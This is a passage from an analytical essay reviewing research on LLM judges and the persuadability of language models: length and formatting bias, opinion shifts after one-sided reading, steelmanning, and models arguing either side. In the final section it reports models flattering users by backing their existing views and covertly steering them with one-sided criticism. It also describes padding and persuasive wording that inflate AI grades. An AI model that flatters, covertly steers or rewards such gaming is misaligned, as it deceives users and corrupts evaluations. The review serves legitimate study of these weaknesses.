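filler preference = share of pairs where the longer answer wins − share where the shorter answer wins

If the longer answer wins 30 of 50 comparisons, the shorter wins 10, and 10 are ties, the score is 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40.

The second test cuts a complete answer short. Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length at the end of a sentence. Here the longer answer really is better. The two tests together distinguish three kinds of judge:

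| What the judge responds to | Filler test | Cut-answer test |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Prefers the longer answer | Prefers the complete answer |
| Quality only | Declares a tie or prefers the shorter answer | Prefers the complete answer |
| Neither | Shows no preference | Is right about half the time |

The complete answer is both longer and better, so the second test can't show whether a judge prefers it for its length or its quality. The test does identify judges that can't assess answers, whose neutral scores on the filler test would otherwise look like fairness.

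| Judge | Filler preference | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Filler clearly won some comparisons that should have been ties. But Soumik's conclusion that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length regardless of quality is too strong, because a judge that looked only at length would score +1.00 on the filler test, and these models scored lower.

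The scores for Claude and GPT-4o suggest no clear preference between shorter and longer answers. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. With 50 pairs and no ties, a judge picking at random would score beyond ±0.28 about one time in twenty. By that standard, only Llama and Gemini Pro showed a clear bias, although ties would lower the threshold somewhat.

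In 16 of the 50 filler pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the verdicts by actual length, so the answer counted as longer in them was the original. Soumik also didn't have people check that the filler was worthless, and some elaboration does make an answer easier to follow.

For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer science graduate students compared 250 padded answers with the originals to check that the padding hadn't changed their quality. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads answers by repeating their own sentences, which can't add information. This repetition is closer to what rhetorical essayists do, like the library writer who keeps saying that people come on Sundays.

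Despite its flaws, Soumik's test shows why a low correlation is not enough to rule out an effect of padding. Norman and colleagues included the same five models and found correlations below 0.003 for Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference in their results. But the low correlations for newer models such as GPT-5.4 are still weak evidence that those models ignore padding.

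### Headings and bullet points

Formatting affected the verdicts more than length did for every judge except Llama. Soumik gave the judges the same content as plain prose and with formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for the formatted version was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

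Two human annotators, one of them Soumik, showed a weaker preference for formatting than most of the judges did. They compared 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

The effect was much weaker for creative writing, where the scores ranged from −0.45 to +0.40, so it may matter less when a judge compares two essays written in ordinary paragraphs. It could matter a good deal when a model turns an essay's argument into a tidy outline, because a judge might grade the outline above the essay even though both give the same reasons.

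### Remedies for biased judges

Soumik tried nine remedies. The one that worked best on ordinary chatbot answers gives the judge marking criteria, asks for a step-by-step analysis, and runs each comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie. This table shows how often the judges agreed with people on 400 comparisons, alongside their filler preference:

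| Judge | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combined remedy | Filler preference, plain prompt | Filler preference, combined remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

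The remedy made three judges agree with people noticeably more often, but it also raised the filler preference of all but Gemini Pro. Perhaps the people who supplied the human verdicts also liked longer answers, so a judge could agree with them more by becoming more biased. The marking criteria may also have contributed, since they include completeness and depth of reasoning, and filler can be mistaken for both. Soumik found no remedy that reliably reduced the preference for length across the judges.

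Which remedies work also depends on the material. Soumik used another set of 200 pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, so they more closely resemble a polished essay with a bad inference. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy on these pairs from 74% to 87% but helped the other judges little or not at all. Judging each pair in both orders and recording disagreements as ties lowered accuracy for all five judges, by up to 11 percentage points. One answer in each pair was clearly better, so recording a tie discarded correct verdicts.

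Running a judge repeatedly also fails to reveal a consistent bias, because the bias produces the same verdict each time. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was highly consistent when they repeated the same comparison. But when they showed each pair in both orders, the answer in one of the two positions won about 69% of the time.

For reward models, researchers can try to remove the influence of length from the score. *One Bias After Another* reports how this worked on school mathematics problems, where the model had to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one:

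| Reward model | Short answer correct, before | Short answer correct, after | Long answer correct, before | Long answer correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the three judges, did well at recognising long correct answers mostly because it favoured length. After the correction for length, it did no better than guessing. The other two favoured short answers, and the correction helped them because they could also judge the mathematics. So correcting for length helps only if the judge can assess quality, and anyone who assumes that all judges favour long answers could correct in the wrong direction.

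### Judges that reason first

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models answering directly with the same models reasoning first. The researchers tested the largest, with 4 billion parameters, for bias. To test the effect of padding, they had another model add redundant sentences to the worse answer in each pair. To test the effect of majority opinion, they added a line saying that 90% of people thought one answer was better. They also tried adding an irrelevant sentence about one of the assistants volunteering at an animal shelter.

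| What they added | Verdicts unchanged, answering directly | Verdicts unchanged, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Claimed majority of 90% | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Redundant sentences in the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

The claimed majority changed only slightly more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence, which changed about one in nine when the model answered directly. Most of the apparent deference to the majority may therefore be ordinary instability.

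Padding with redundant sentences had a larger effect, but only on some questions. On mathematics and programming problems, it left 88.3% of the direct verdicts unchanged, slightly more than the irrelevant sentence did. On difficult chat questions, where the two answers often differ in subtle ways, only 59.5% stayed the same. Reasoning before the verdict raised that figure to 71.9%.

These results seem to conflict with Soumik's, where asking only for step-by-step analysis also raised four of the five judges' preference for filler and left the fifth's unchanged. A difference between the tests may explain this. Jayarao and colleagues padded an answer that was already worse, so a judge that reasoned more could find what was wrong with it. In Soumik's filler pairs, neither answer was supposed to be better, so a judge looking for a difference may have counted the extra detail as an advantage. If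 so, reasoning would help most when one essay has a fault to find, and least when two essays make the same argument at different lengths.

### Persuasive wording and legal substance

Persuasive wording can sway both LLM and human judges. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, found that persuasive language raised LLM judges' scores for incorrect mathematics solutions by up to 8% on average. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that slanted presentation moved the verdicts of 369 human readers by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points.

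Model judges also respond to substance. The best evidence is the legal study from the previous section, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, by Suttle and Lillis. They used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words.

To separate legal content from rhetorical form, Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against a copy of itself and gave only one of them a summary of the arguments from the real case. Both were equally skilled with words, so any advantage for the informed copy should come mainly from having better arguments.

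| Judge | Informed GPT-4o beat uninformed GPT-4o | Informed GPT-5.1 beat uninformed GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (without reasoning) | 68.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 52.4% |

If the summary made no difference, the informed copy would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead in all eight match-ups. The evidence is weaker if the four judges read the same arguments, as they did in the main experiment, because the eight results would then not be independent. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself. The summary seems to have helped GPT-4o more than the newer GPT-5.1, which may have produced most of the lawyers' points without it.

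A comparison of American and Irish cases also suggests that content matters. Models are probably more accurate about American law than Irish law, so they should be better at recognising a strong legal point in an American case. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the choice of advocate affected the verdict more in American cases than in Irish ones. But there were only five cases from each country, so the particular cases chosen could explain the difference.

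However, better points don't fully explain why some advocates won more often. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time, depending on the judge. If the weaker advocates had lost only because they missed the best points, giving every advocate the summary of the original arguments should have closed most of the gap. When Suttle and Lillis did this, the average gap shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The remaining gap could come from fluency or from skill in choosing the best points and explaining them, which a fair grader should reward. Suttle and Lillis say they can't tell how much each contributed.

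Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both favoured GPT-5.1, as the model judges did. But neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. This may mean the model judges were responding to a quality that matters less to lawyers. The graduates are a weak standard, though, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs.

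Some judges' decisions varied with the number of arguments each side made, even though every advocate had the same word limit. The four Qwen set-ups and one GPT-5-nano set-up significantly favoured the side that made more arguments, while two Gemini 3 Pro set-ups and one GPT-5.1 set-up favoured the side that made fewer. Splitting one reason into three might therefore have raised a grade from the Qwen judges. But the counts are rough, because the two people who checked a sample of 50 texts agreed on the number of arguments in only one.

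A judge can also seem hard to sway because it can't evaluate arguments. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by the choice of advocate, but reversing the order of the parties changed its verdict in 58% of trials. When it read only an argument against the verdict it had given without arguments, it switched 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in 7% to 11% of such trials, so its resistance probably came from its own assessment of the case. A judge's indifference to style is therefore reassuring only if the judge can tell good arguments from bad ones.

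### From short answers to whole essays

Almost all of this evidence comes from texts of a few hundred words or less. The legal arguments are the closest to essays because they are persuasive prose about questions with no agreed answer. The chatbot answers are less similar, but the results for difficult chat questions suggest that padding affects a verdict most when the judge can't check which answer is right. A judge usually can't check whether an essay is right either, so the averages for short answers may understate the problem for essays.

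Greater length could also lower the grade. Models tend to leave out reasons when they summarise long documents, and a judge may likewise overlook a decisive reason surrounded by pages of padding. None of these studies added thousands of words to a fixed argument, so even the direction of the effect on a long essay is uncertain.

The filler also differs, because Gemini's elaborations were meant to contain nothing new, while an essayist pads with stories, jokes and memorable repetition. Some of that material is persuasive, and some contains premises, like the grandmother's six-day week. A judge that grades the version with the story higher may be biased, or it may be crediting a reason that the shorter version lacks.

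Most of these judges also compared two answers side by side. A judge that grades one essay at a time has no shorter version for comparison, so it may be less likely to notice that a paragraph adds nothing, but it also can't use length to choose between two similar answers. In the closest evidence on whole essays, most automatic evaluators preferred model-written essays to human ones with the same thesis. The supporting reasons differed too, so this doesn't show whether padding or persuasive language raises the grade. A long essay might also affect its grade by changing the model's opinion of the subject.

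The finding most likely to carry over to other models is that judges differ in how they treat padding. Soumik's five judges ranged from a clear preference for filler to no clear preference, and some reward models penalised length. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would grade a padded essay. Anyone who relies on a particular judge would need to test it, using their planned prompt, on essays that give the same reasons with different padding.

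## Whether long one-sided reading moves the model's own opinion

A model that has just read thousands of words in favour of a claim may be more inclined to accept it, and may then grade the essay more generously. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the first of these effects in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models political questions, had them read a long work from one side of politics, and asked the same questions again. A model's "opinion" here means the answer it gives. The text stays in the conversation and doesn't alter the model itself, so a new conversation starts from the old opinions.

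### Fifty-one questions before and after a book

The model had to either support or oppose proposals on topics such as gun control, abortion and free community college. It was then given up to 80,000 words of a political work, asked to summarise the parts that captured the work's spirit, and asked the same questions again. Seven of the 14 works lean conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*. The other seven lean progressive, including the first volume of Karl Marx's *Capital* and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*.

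This table shows the share of answers that changed in four leading models from 2025. The last two columns are averages of the study's figures for individual works.

| Model | All works | Conservative works | Progressive works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 34.2% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 27.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 15.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 15.4% | 10.6% |

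Grok changed about 14 of its 51 answers after a typical work. GPT-5's overall figure may be too high, since its results for single works average only 10.4%. Geng and colleagues think the conservative works had more effect because the models started out leaning progressive. GPT-5 initially took the conservative side on only 21.6% of the questions, so conservative works could change more of its answers.

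The study also reports much larger shifts in conversations where another model argued back. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after debates and 72.7% after up to ten rounds with a persuader that relied on facts. Those conversations were about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, so the figures can't be compared directly with the reading results. A rhetorical essay falls somewhere between the two settings, because it is written to persuade but can't respond to the reader's objections.

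Some of the changes after reading are probably random. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that statistical tests suggest the shifts are not noise. But the tests for each model only check whether the share of changed answers is above zero. A share can't be negative, so a model that answered at random would pass too. Claude and Gemini each changed 9.8% of their answers after reading Machiavelli's *The Prince*, which has little to do with the minimum wage or student debt. In practical tasks, such as approving or refusing applicants at a border checkpoint, Gemini's decisions changed in 23% to 33% of cases whichever work it had read, which looks more like ordinary variation than persuasion. Having the models read an unrelated text of the same length, such as a cookery book, would have shown how many answers change without a relevant argument.

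The direction of the changes is better evidence that reading affects the models' opinions. When the models rated their agreement from 0 to 100, *The Conservative Mind* moved Grok's ratings an average of 54.7 points away from its original side, and Claude's 27.8 points. Shifts that large are very unlikely to be random variation. No progressive work moved any model's average by more than 5 points on this measure, partly because those works mostly supported what the models already said.

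### Longer excerpts

Geng and colleagues also gave the four models in the table excerpts of different lengths from four works: 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens (roughly 4,000, 15,000 or 60,000 words). For the two conservative works, *The Conservative Mind* and the policy programme *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, longer excerpts generally changed more answers. For the two progressive works, by Jürgen Habermas and Amartya Sen, changes came early or not at all. The researchers had picked works that produced observable changes, so other books may not show the same pattern.

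A longer excerpt of a policy programme contains more arguments about more policies, and a reader who takes arguments seriously should change more answers after reading more of them. A larger shift after a longer excerpt therefore doesn't show that length alone changes a model's opinion. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that persuasive messages generally swayed models more when the persuader could write at greater length, with diminishing returns, but those longer messages also had room for more reasons.

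Length alone seems to have little effect on a model's answers, at least with short texts. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) compared misleading persuasive paragraphs with neutral ones of the same length, using models that answer questions about images. Accuracy stayed close to 100% after several neutral paragraphs but fell sharply after a single persuasive one. The experiment tested only paragraphs and factual questions, so it doesn't rule out that the length of a whole book could affect a model's opinions.

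### What a reasonable reader would do

Changing one's mind after reading a good argument is what a reasonable reader does. Probability theory gives a rough standard for how far to move. If each reason is independent of the others, then:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of reason 1 × strength of reason 2 × ...

The strength of a reason is how many times more likely we would be to find it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader of the library passage starts with even odds that Sunday is the busiest day. The door counter has a strength of 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 1. A separate record, such as the number of books borrowed each day, has a strength of 2 and raises them to 6 to 1. Repeating "Sunday is when people come" should not change the odds. A reader who treated each of three mentions of the door counter as new evidence would reach 3 × 3 ×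 3 × 2, or 54 to 1, because of repetition alone.

A reasonable reader also allows for one-sidedness. A competent advocate can find something to say for almost any position, so a few good points on one side are weak evidence. The reader therefore considers whether the points are better than those we would expect an advocate to find even if the position were wrong, and how they compare with the points left out.

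By this standard, some of the changes after reading look too large. Grok changed 47.1% of its answers after reading *The Conservative Mind*, a well-known book that was probably in its training data, along with many replies to it. Someone who had already weighed both sides would have little reason to change so many answers after rereading one of them. However, a model trained on a text hasn't necessarily weighed its arguments, and a general philosophy can reasonably affect a reader's views on many policies. AIhub's article leaves open which of a model's beliefs should change with reading.

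### The same case in fewer words

To separate volume from argument, researchers would have to compare each long work with a brief statement of the same arguments. Geng and colleagues didn't make that comparison. The closest they came was to find the sentences in six of the works that were most similar in meaning to each of ten survey topics. They then either removed those sentences or gave the model nothing else to read. These are Grok's results for the three conservative works:

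| What Grok 4 read | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The full text | 90.0% |
| The text without its 10 most relevant sentences | 86.7% |
| The text without its 200 most relevant sentences | 90.0% |
| Only the 10 most relevant sentences | 76.7% |
| Only the 50 most relevant sentences | 90.0% |

The researchers conclude that the shifts come from the broad framing of a whole work, since removing the most relevant sentences made little difference. But in the bottom two rows, ten sentences had most of the effect of a book and fifty had all of it, which suggests that the shifts don't require a book's worth of text. If three works and ten topics gave 30 answers, the gap between 76.7% and 90.0% is only four answers.

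Either part of the text was enough on its own, which suggests a third explanation. Grok may have recognised which side the text was on and answered accordingly, without being persuaded by its reasons or affected by its length. The request to capture the work's spirit could have encouraged this, because the political questions followed in the same conversation.

The experiment can't settle the question. The short version consisted of sentences that mention the topic, which are not necessarily the writer's reasons, so it wasn't the same case stated briefly. Grok also changed nearly every answer on these topics after the full text, so a longer text could have had little further effect. DeepSeek-V3.1, the only other model in this experiment, changed too few answers to show a clear pattern.

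A second study confirms that a few sentences can be enough to change a model's answers. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote 30 disputed questions about history, politics and religion, with three to seven plain, one-sentence arguments for one side of each. Five open models answered each question 50 times with the arguments and 50 times without. When the arguments came as one paragraph and the question was direct, the models moved to the side the arguments supported on 10% to 53% of the questions, depending on the model and the wording.

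One model, gpt-oss-120b, was tested in both studies. It changed 6.7% of its answers after reading books, but moved to the other side on 37% or 47% of Cisneros-Velarde's questions after reading a single paragraph. The two studies used different questions, and many of the answers that moved had been neutral rather than opposed. But the paragraph addressed the exact question, which most pages of a book do not, so relevance seems to have mattered far more than length for this model.

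Cisneros-Velarde found no clear trend with the number of arguments. This is weak evidence against an effect of volume, because each question had its own fixed list of arguments, so lists of different lengths were also about different questions. Giving the models three and then seven arguments on the same question would be a better test.

Cisneros-Velarde also replaced the arguments with ones from other questions, and the models then agreed less often. The author takes this as evidence that the models responded to the content of the arguments and weren't just agreeing with the user. The swap doesn't fully separate these explanations, because arguments for one side also hint at what the user believes, and replacing them with irrelevant ones removes that hint along with the reasons.

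### Repetition without new reasons

Repeating a point adds volume to an essay without adding argument, so repetition isolates the effect of volume better than a longer book does. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four small models play social media users. Each model was shown five feeds that all contained the same statement, then rated the truth of that statement and three unseen ones from 1 to 7.

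| Model | Change in truth rating for the repeated statement |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) |

The feeds gave no reasons for the statement, so a rise of a full point is hard to justify. Qwen also rated the repeated statements as more important and more interesting, which suggests a general preference for the familiar. But the comparison was between five appearances and none, so a single appearance might have raised the ratings just as much.

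In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier repetition on six open models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. They followed a question with up to 1,000 copies of a sentence asserting a particular answer. The effect of adding copies levelled off. Some answers flipped almost at once, some only after many copies, and some never. The researchers also proved that, under idealised conditions such as an unlimited context window, a model's preference between two answers approaches a limit as the number of copies grows.

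They conclude that repetition doesn't act as accumulating evidence. This is reassuring about extreme cases, because no amount of repetition will change some answers. But a model that changes its answer after the hundredth copy does so for no new reason, when a reasonable reader's opinion would have stopped changing after the first.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models strongly discount exact repetitions, but essayists seldom repeat themselves word for word. According to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), earlier studies showed that a model can recognise that two reports share a source without using that fact when it combines them. A model might therefore treat a reworded point as a second reason, although neither source tested this on essays.

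### Loaded terms and premises

A writer can also signal a side through vocabulary, without adding length or reasons. For Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, the test was whether a model's stance changes when a question says "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". They asked ten models matched pairs of questions on subjects such as climate policy, abortion and gun control. This table shows how often the change of terms alone reversed the side that a model supported:

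| Models | Multiple choice | Open text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The closed models were Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna, all from 2026. Luna accounts for nearly all of their reversals. Its reversal rate in multiple choice was 20.9%, compared with at most 0.9% for the other two. The reversal rate for open-text answers is less certain, because for the open models it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which LLM judge classified the answers.

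Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms aren't exact synonyms. "Illegal" includes a claim that "undocumented" leaves out, which could justify a small change in the answer. Switching to support for the opposite policy is harder to justify, since the question is about the same people.

Loaded premises had a larger effect than loaded terms. One version of a question might mention pressure on public services before asking about immigration, and another might mention economic growth. Opposing premises moved the average answer by 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for terms. But some of these questions asked the model to agree or disagree with different statements. A model could agree both that immigration strains services and that it helps growth without any change of opinion.

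In these experiments the loaded words were in the question, and nobody has tested whether their effect builds up over a long essay. An essay's loaded words could still reach a grader if a model extracts the thesis in the writer's own terms. The grader would then be asked whether an argument about "illegal immigrants" is sound, which closely resembles the tested case.

### From a changed opinion to a changed grade

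None of these studies had a model grade what it had read, so any effect on grades is an inference. The inference is that the essay makes the model more likely to accept its claim, as the reading experiment suggests it can, and that the model gives higher marks to arguments whose conclusions it accepts.

Separate evidence supports the second step. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), most of the models tested were better at judging whether a conclusion followed when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not. People have the same weakness. An invented example is the argument that every busy library should open on Sundays, and Mill Road should open on Sundays, so Mill Road is busy. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a quiet library might have other reasons to open. Someone who already believes that Mill Road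 is busy is more likely to miss the mistake. The model judges described in the section on debate speeches showed a similar bias when they gave higher scores to bare assertions they had learned to accept.

If both steps hold, a long essay could get a higher grade because reading it made the model more favourable to the claim before the model assessed the premises. This would be hard to notice in the model's explanation of the grade, which would still be about the essay's reasons.

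A change in the model's opinion wouldn't always make its grade less fair. A model that initially disagreed with the essay might otherwise grade it too harshly, and reading could offset some of that bias. Since the models in the reading experiment leaned progressive, a conservative essay might gain more from its length than a progressive one, but it might also face more bias at the start.

Grading in a new conversation should remove most of the effect, because the shift depends on the model having the essay in its context. The grader would see only the extracted claim and reasons, in neutral terms. But the model that extracts them still reads the whole essay, and a shift in its opinion could affect which reasons it keeps and how strongly it states them.

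## Stating a view at its strongest and fairly

A model biased towards an essay's claim may state the argument better than the writer did. A long tradition recommends deliberately strengthening the arguments of people we disagree with, as a courtesy to them. But if a user asks what the essay argues, a strengthened version doesn't answer the question.

### Charity and Rapoport's rules

The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959. In his version, if we are unsure whom a speaker means by a name, we should pick the person of whom most of the speaker's statements are true. Teachers of reasoning later applied the idea to whole arguments, where it guards against the straw man, a weakened, easily refuted version of a view.

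Charity chooses between readings that the text already supports. Steelmanning goes further, because it can add reasons that the text doesn't contain.

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives critics a procedure that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they thank you and wish they had put it that way.
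2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely accepted.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then say a word of criticism.

Step 1 makes the holder of the view the judge of the restatement, which stops critics from certifying their own fairness. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Suppose a model restates the library passage like this:

> Mill Road should not close on Sundays. Sunday is its busiest day, and closing on a quiet weekday would save the council just as much money.

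The last clause of the restatement repairs the argument very well by answering the most obvious objection to it, but it misreports the essay because the writer never mentioned money. The restatement still passes Rapoport's first step, since the writer would probably be delighted with it.

The writer's inference from visitor numbers to the claim doesn't depend on the clause about money, so adding that clause doesn't supply an unstated premise. The clause may also be untrue.

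A user can avoid the conflict by asking for two separate outputs:

| | The author's argument | The best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Mill Road should not close on Sundays | The same |
| Reasons | The door counter's figures; some people can come only on Sundays | The same, plus: closing on a weekday would save as much money |
| Source of the reasons | The essay | The essay, with each addition marked as the model's own |
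| Who can check it | Anyone with the essay | People who oppose Sunday closing, and someone with the council's accounts |
| What it is for | Grading the essay | Deciding whether to accept the claim |

The difference between the columns shows how much of the argument the model had to add. If the repair needs one new premise, the essay was nearly complete, but if it needs five, the model has written most of the case.

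### The ideological Turing test

Rapoport's first step works for an author who can reply. For a view that many people hold, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test in an Econlib post (2011). He was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative positions but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan doubted this, at least among academics, and suggested measuring it.

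Caplan, a libertarian, proposed an ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should try to pass for a human in conversation. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who isn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Readers who couldn't tell the difference would pick the outsider about one time in six.

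The judges have to hold the view being stated. One reader commented under the post that a liberal posing as a conservative would probably find it easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives.

Passing an Ideological Turing Test also requires mimicry, so an outsider could understand a view perfectly and still fail. In Bet On It's *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan admits that questions about current events would expose him because he doesn't follow the news, and that he would struggle to imitate a political mood. Vocabulary could also give someone away, since "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" signal different sides.

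An experiment from 1972 avoids much of this problem, because its judges only had to say whether they agreed with a statement, so a writer didn't need to sound like the other side for an hour. As Econlib describes it, Dawes, Singer and Lemons recruited students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War. Each student wrote statements they thought a typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others for a typical dove. A second group of hawks and doves then judged the statements written for their own side. Both hawks and doves rejected more of the statements written by their opponents than of those written by people who shared their view.

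Neither design measures how strong an argument is. Typical hawks may endorse a poor argument for the war, because they may argue poorly themselves. A steelman has to be strong as well as recognisable to people who hold the view, and those people can vouch only that it is recognisable.

### Arguing either side on request

Language models will readily argue for positions they would not choose themselves. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B. Fifty questions were about public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The others covered moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI.

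Each question came with two opposing one-sentence answers. To find a model's own side, the researchers asked it six times which answer it would choose if it had to. "Own side" means only this forced choice. They then started new conversations and made three kinds of request:

- Advocacy: give the strongest good-faith argument for one answer, written as someone who holds that view.
- Hypothetical: the user has been asked the question, leans towards one answer and wants help thinking it through.
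- Advice: the same, except that the user is the one who has to decide.

Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how strongly each response backed either answer, on a scale from −4 to +4. The researchers set the signs so that a positive score always favours the model's own side. Let *a* be the score when the request favours the model's side, and *b* the score when it favours the other side. Then:

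own influence = (a + b) / 2

ask influence = (a − b) / 2

A model that argues fully for whichever side the user names scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. Asked about student debt, Grok argued fully against cancellation whichever way the user leaned, so it scored +4 and +4, with an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0. A model that never takes a side scores 0 on both.

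On advocacy, all six models argued for either side with almost no influence from their own views. The influence of the request averaged 3.87 out of a possible 4.

This is good news for anyone who wants a model to repair an argument it rejects, but "full strength" here refers only to how firmly an argument backed a side. The judges were instructed to ignore how good, persuasive or accurate it was. A model could therefore score 4 for both a brilliant case for its own side and a feeble but equally one-sided case for the other. The models also received a one-sentence position rather than an essay, so they may fall back on the general reasons that Kim and colleagues saw replacing writers' specific ones.

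### Helping the user think

The same models behaved very differently when the user asked for help thinking a question through. These are the hypothetical results for public policy. In the two middle columns, *a* is the sum of the influence scores and *b* is own influence minus ask influence.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Average score when the user shares the model's side | Average score when the user opposes it | Replies with no verdict |
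|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.93 | +0.11 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly backed whatever the user already thought. Claude and Muse usually declined to reach a verdict, though apparently for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%.

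When users opposed Grok's side, its replies averaged almost exactly neutral. Grok nearly always reached a verdict, so it must have overridden users on some questions and agreed with them on others. Pradhan and colleagues' claim that Grok overrides the user is therefore true of some questions but not of its average reply.

In the advice version, where the user had a real decision to make, ask influence fell by about half a point on average and own influence hardly changed.

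The models pressed their own views hardest on moral questions. The paper reports that every model did so more than four times as hard as on policy, but this can't be right for Grok, which scored 1.52 on policy, because four times that is more than the scale's maximum of 4. A good adviser would also apply some of this pressure. In one dilemma, an executive is deciding whether to secretly look at a competitor's confidential information. Claude argued against it whichever way the user leaned, and few people would want it to make the best case for spying instead.

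In the hypothetical version, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when it differed from the model's own, and 16% of the time when the two agreed. Of all the critical replies, 85% never stated a view as the model's own. The paper calls this covert steering, a term that fits some replies better than others. Grok told a user who favoured cancelling student debt, "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale." Grok's view counts as undisclosed because it wasn't presented as an opinion, but the disagreement is obvious.

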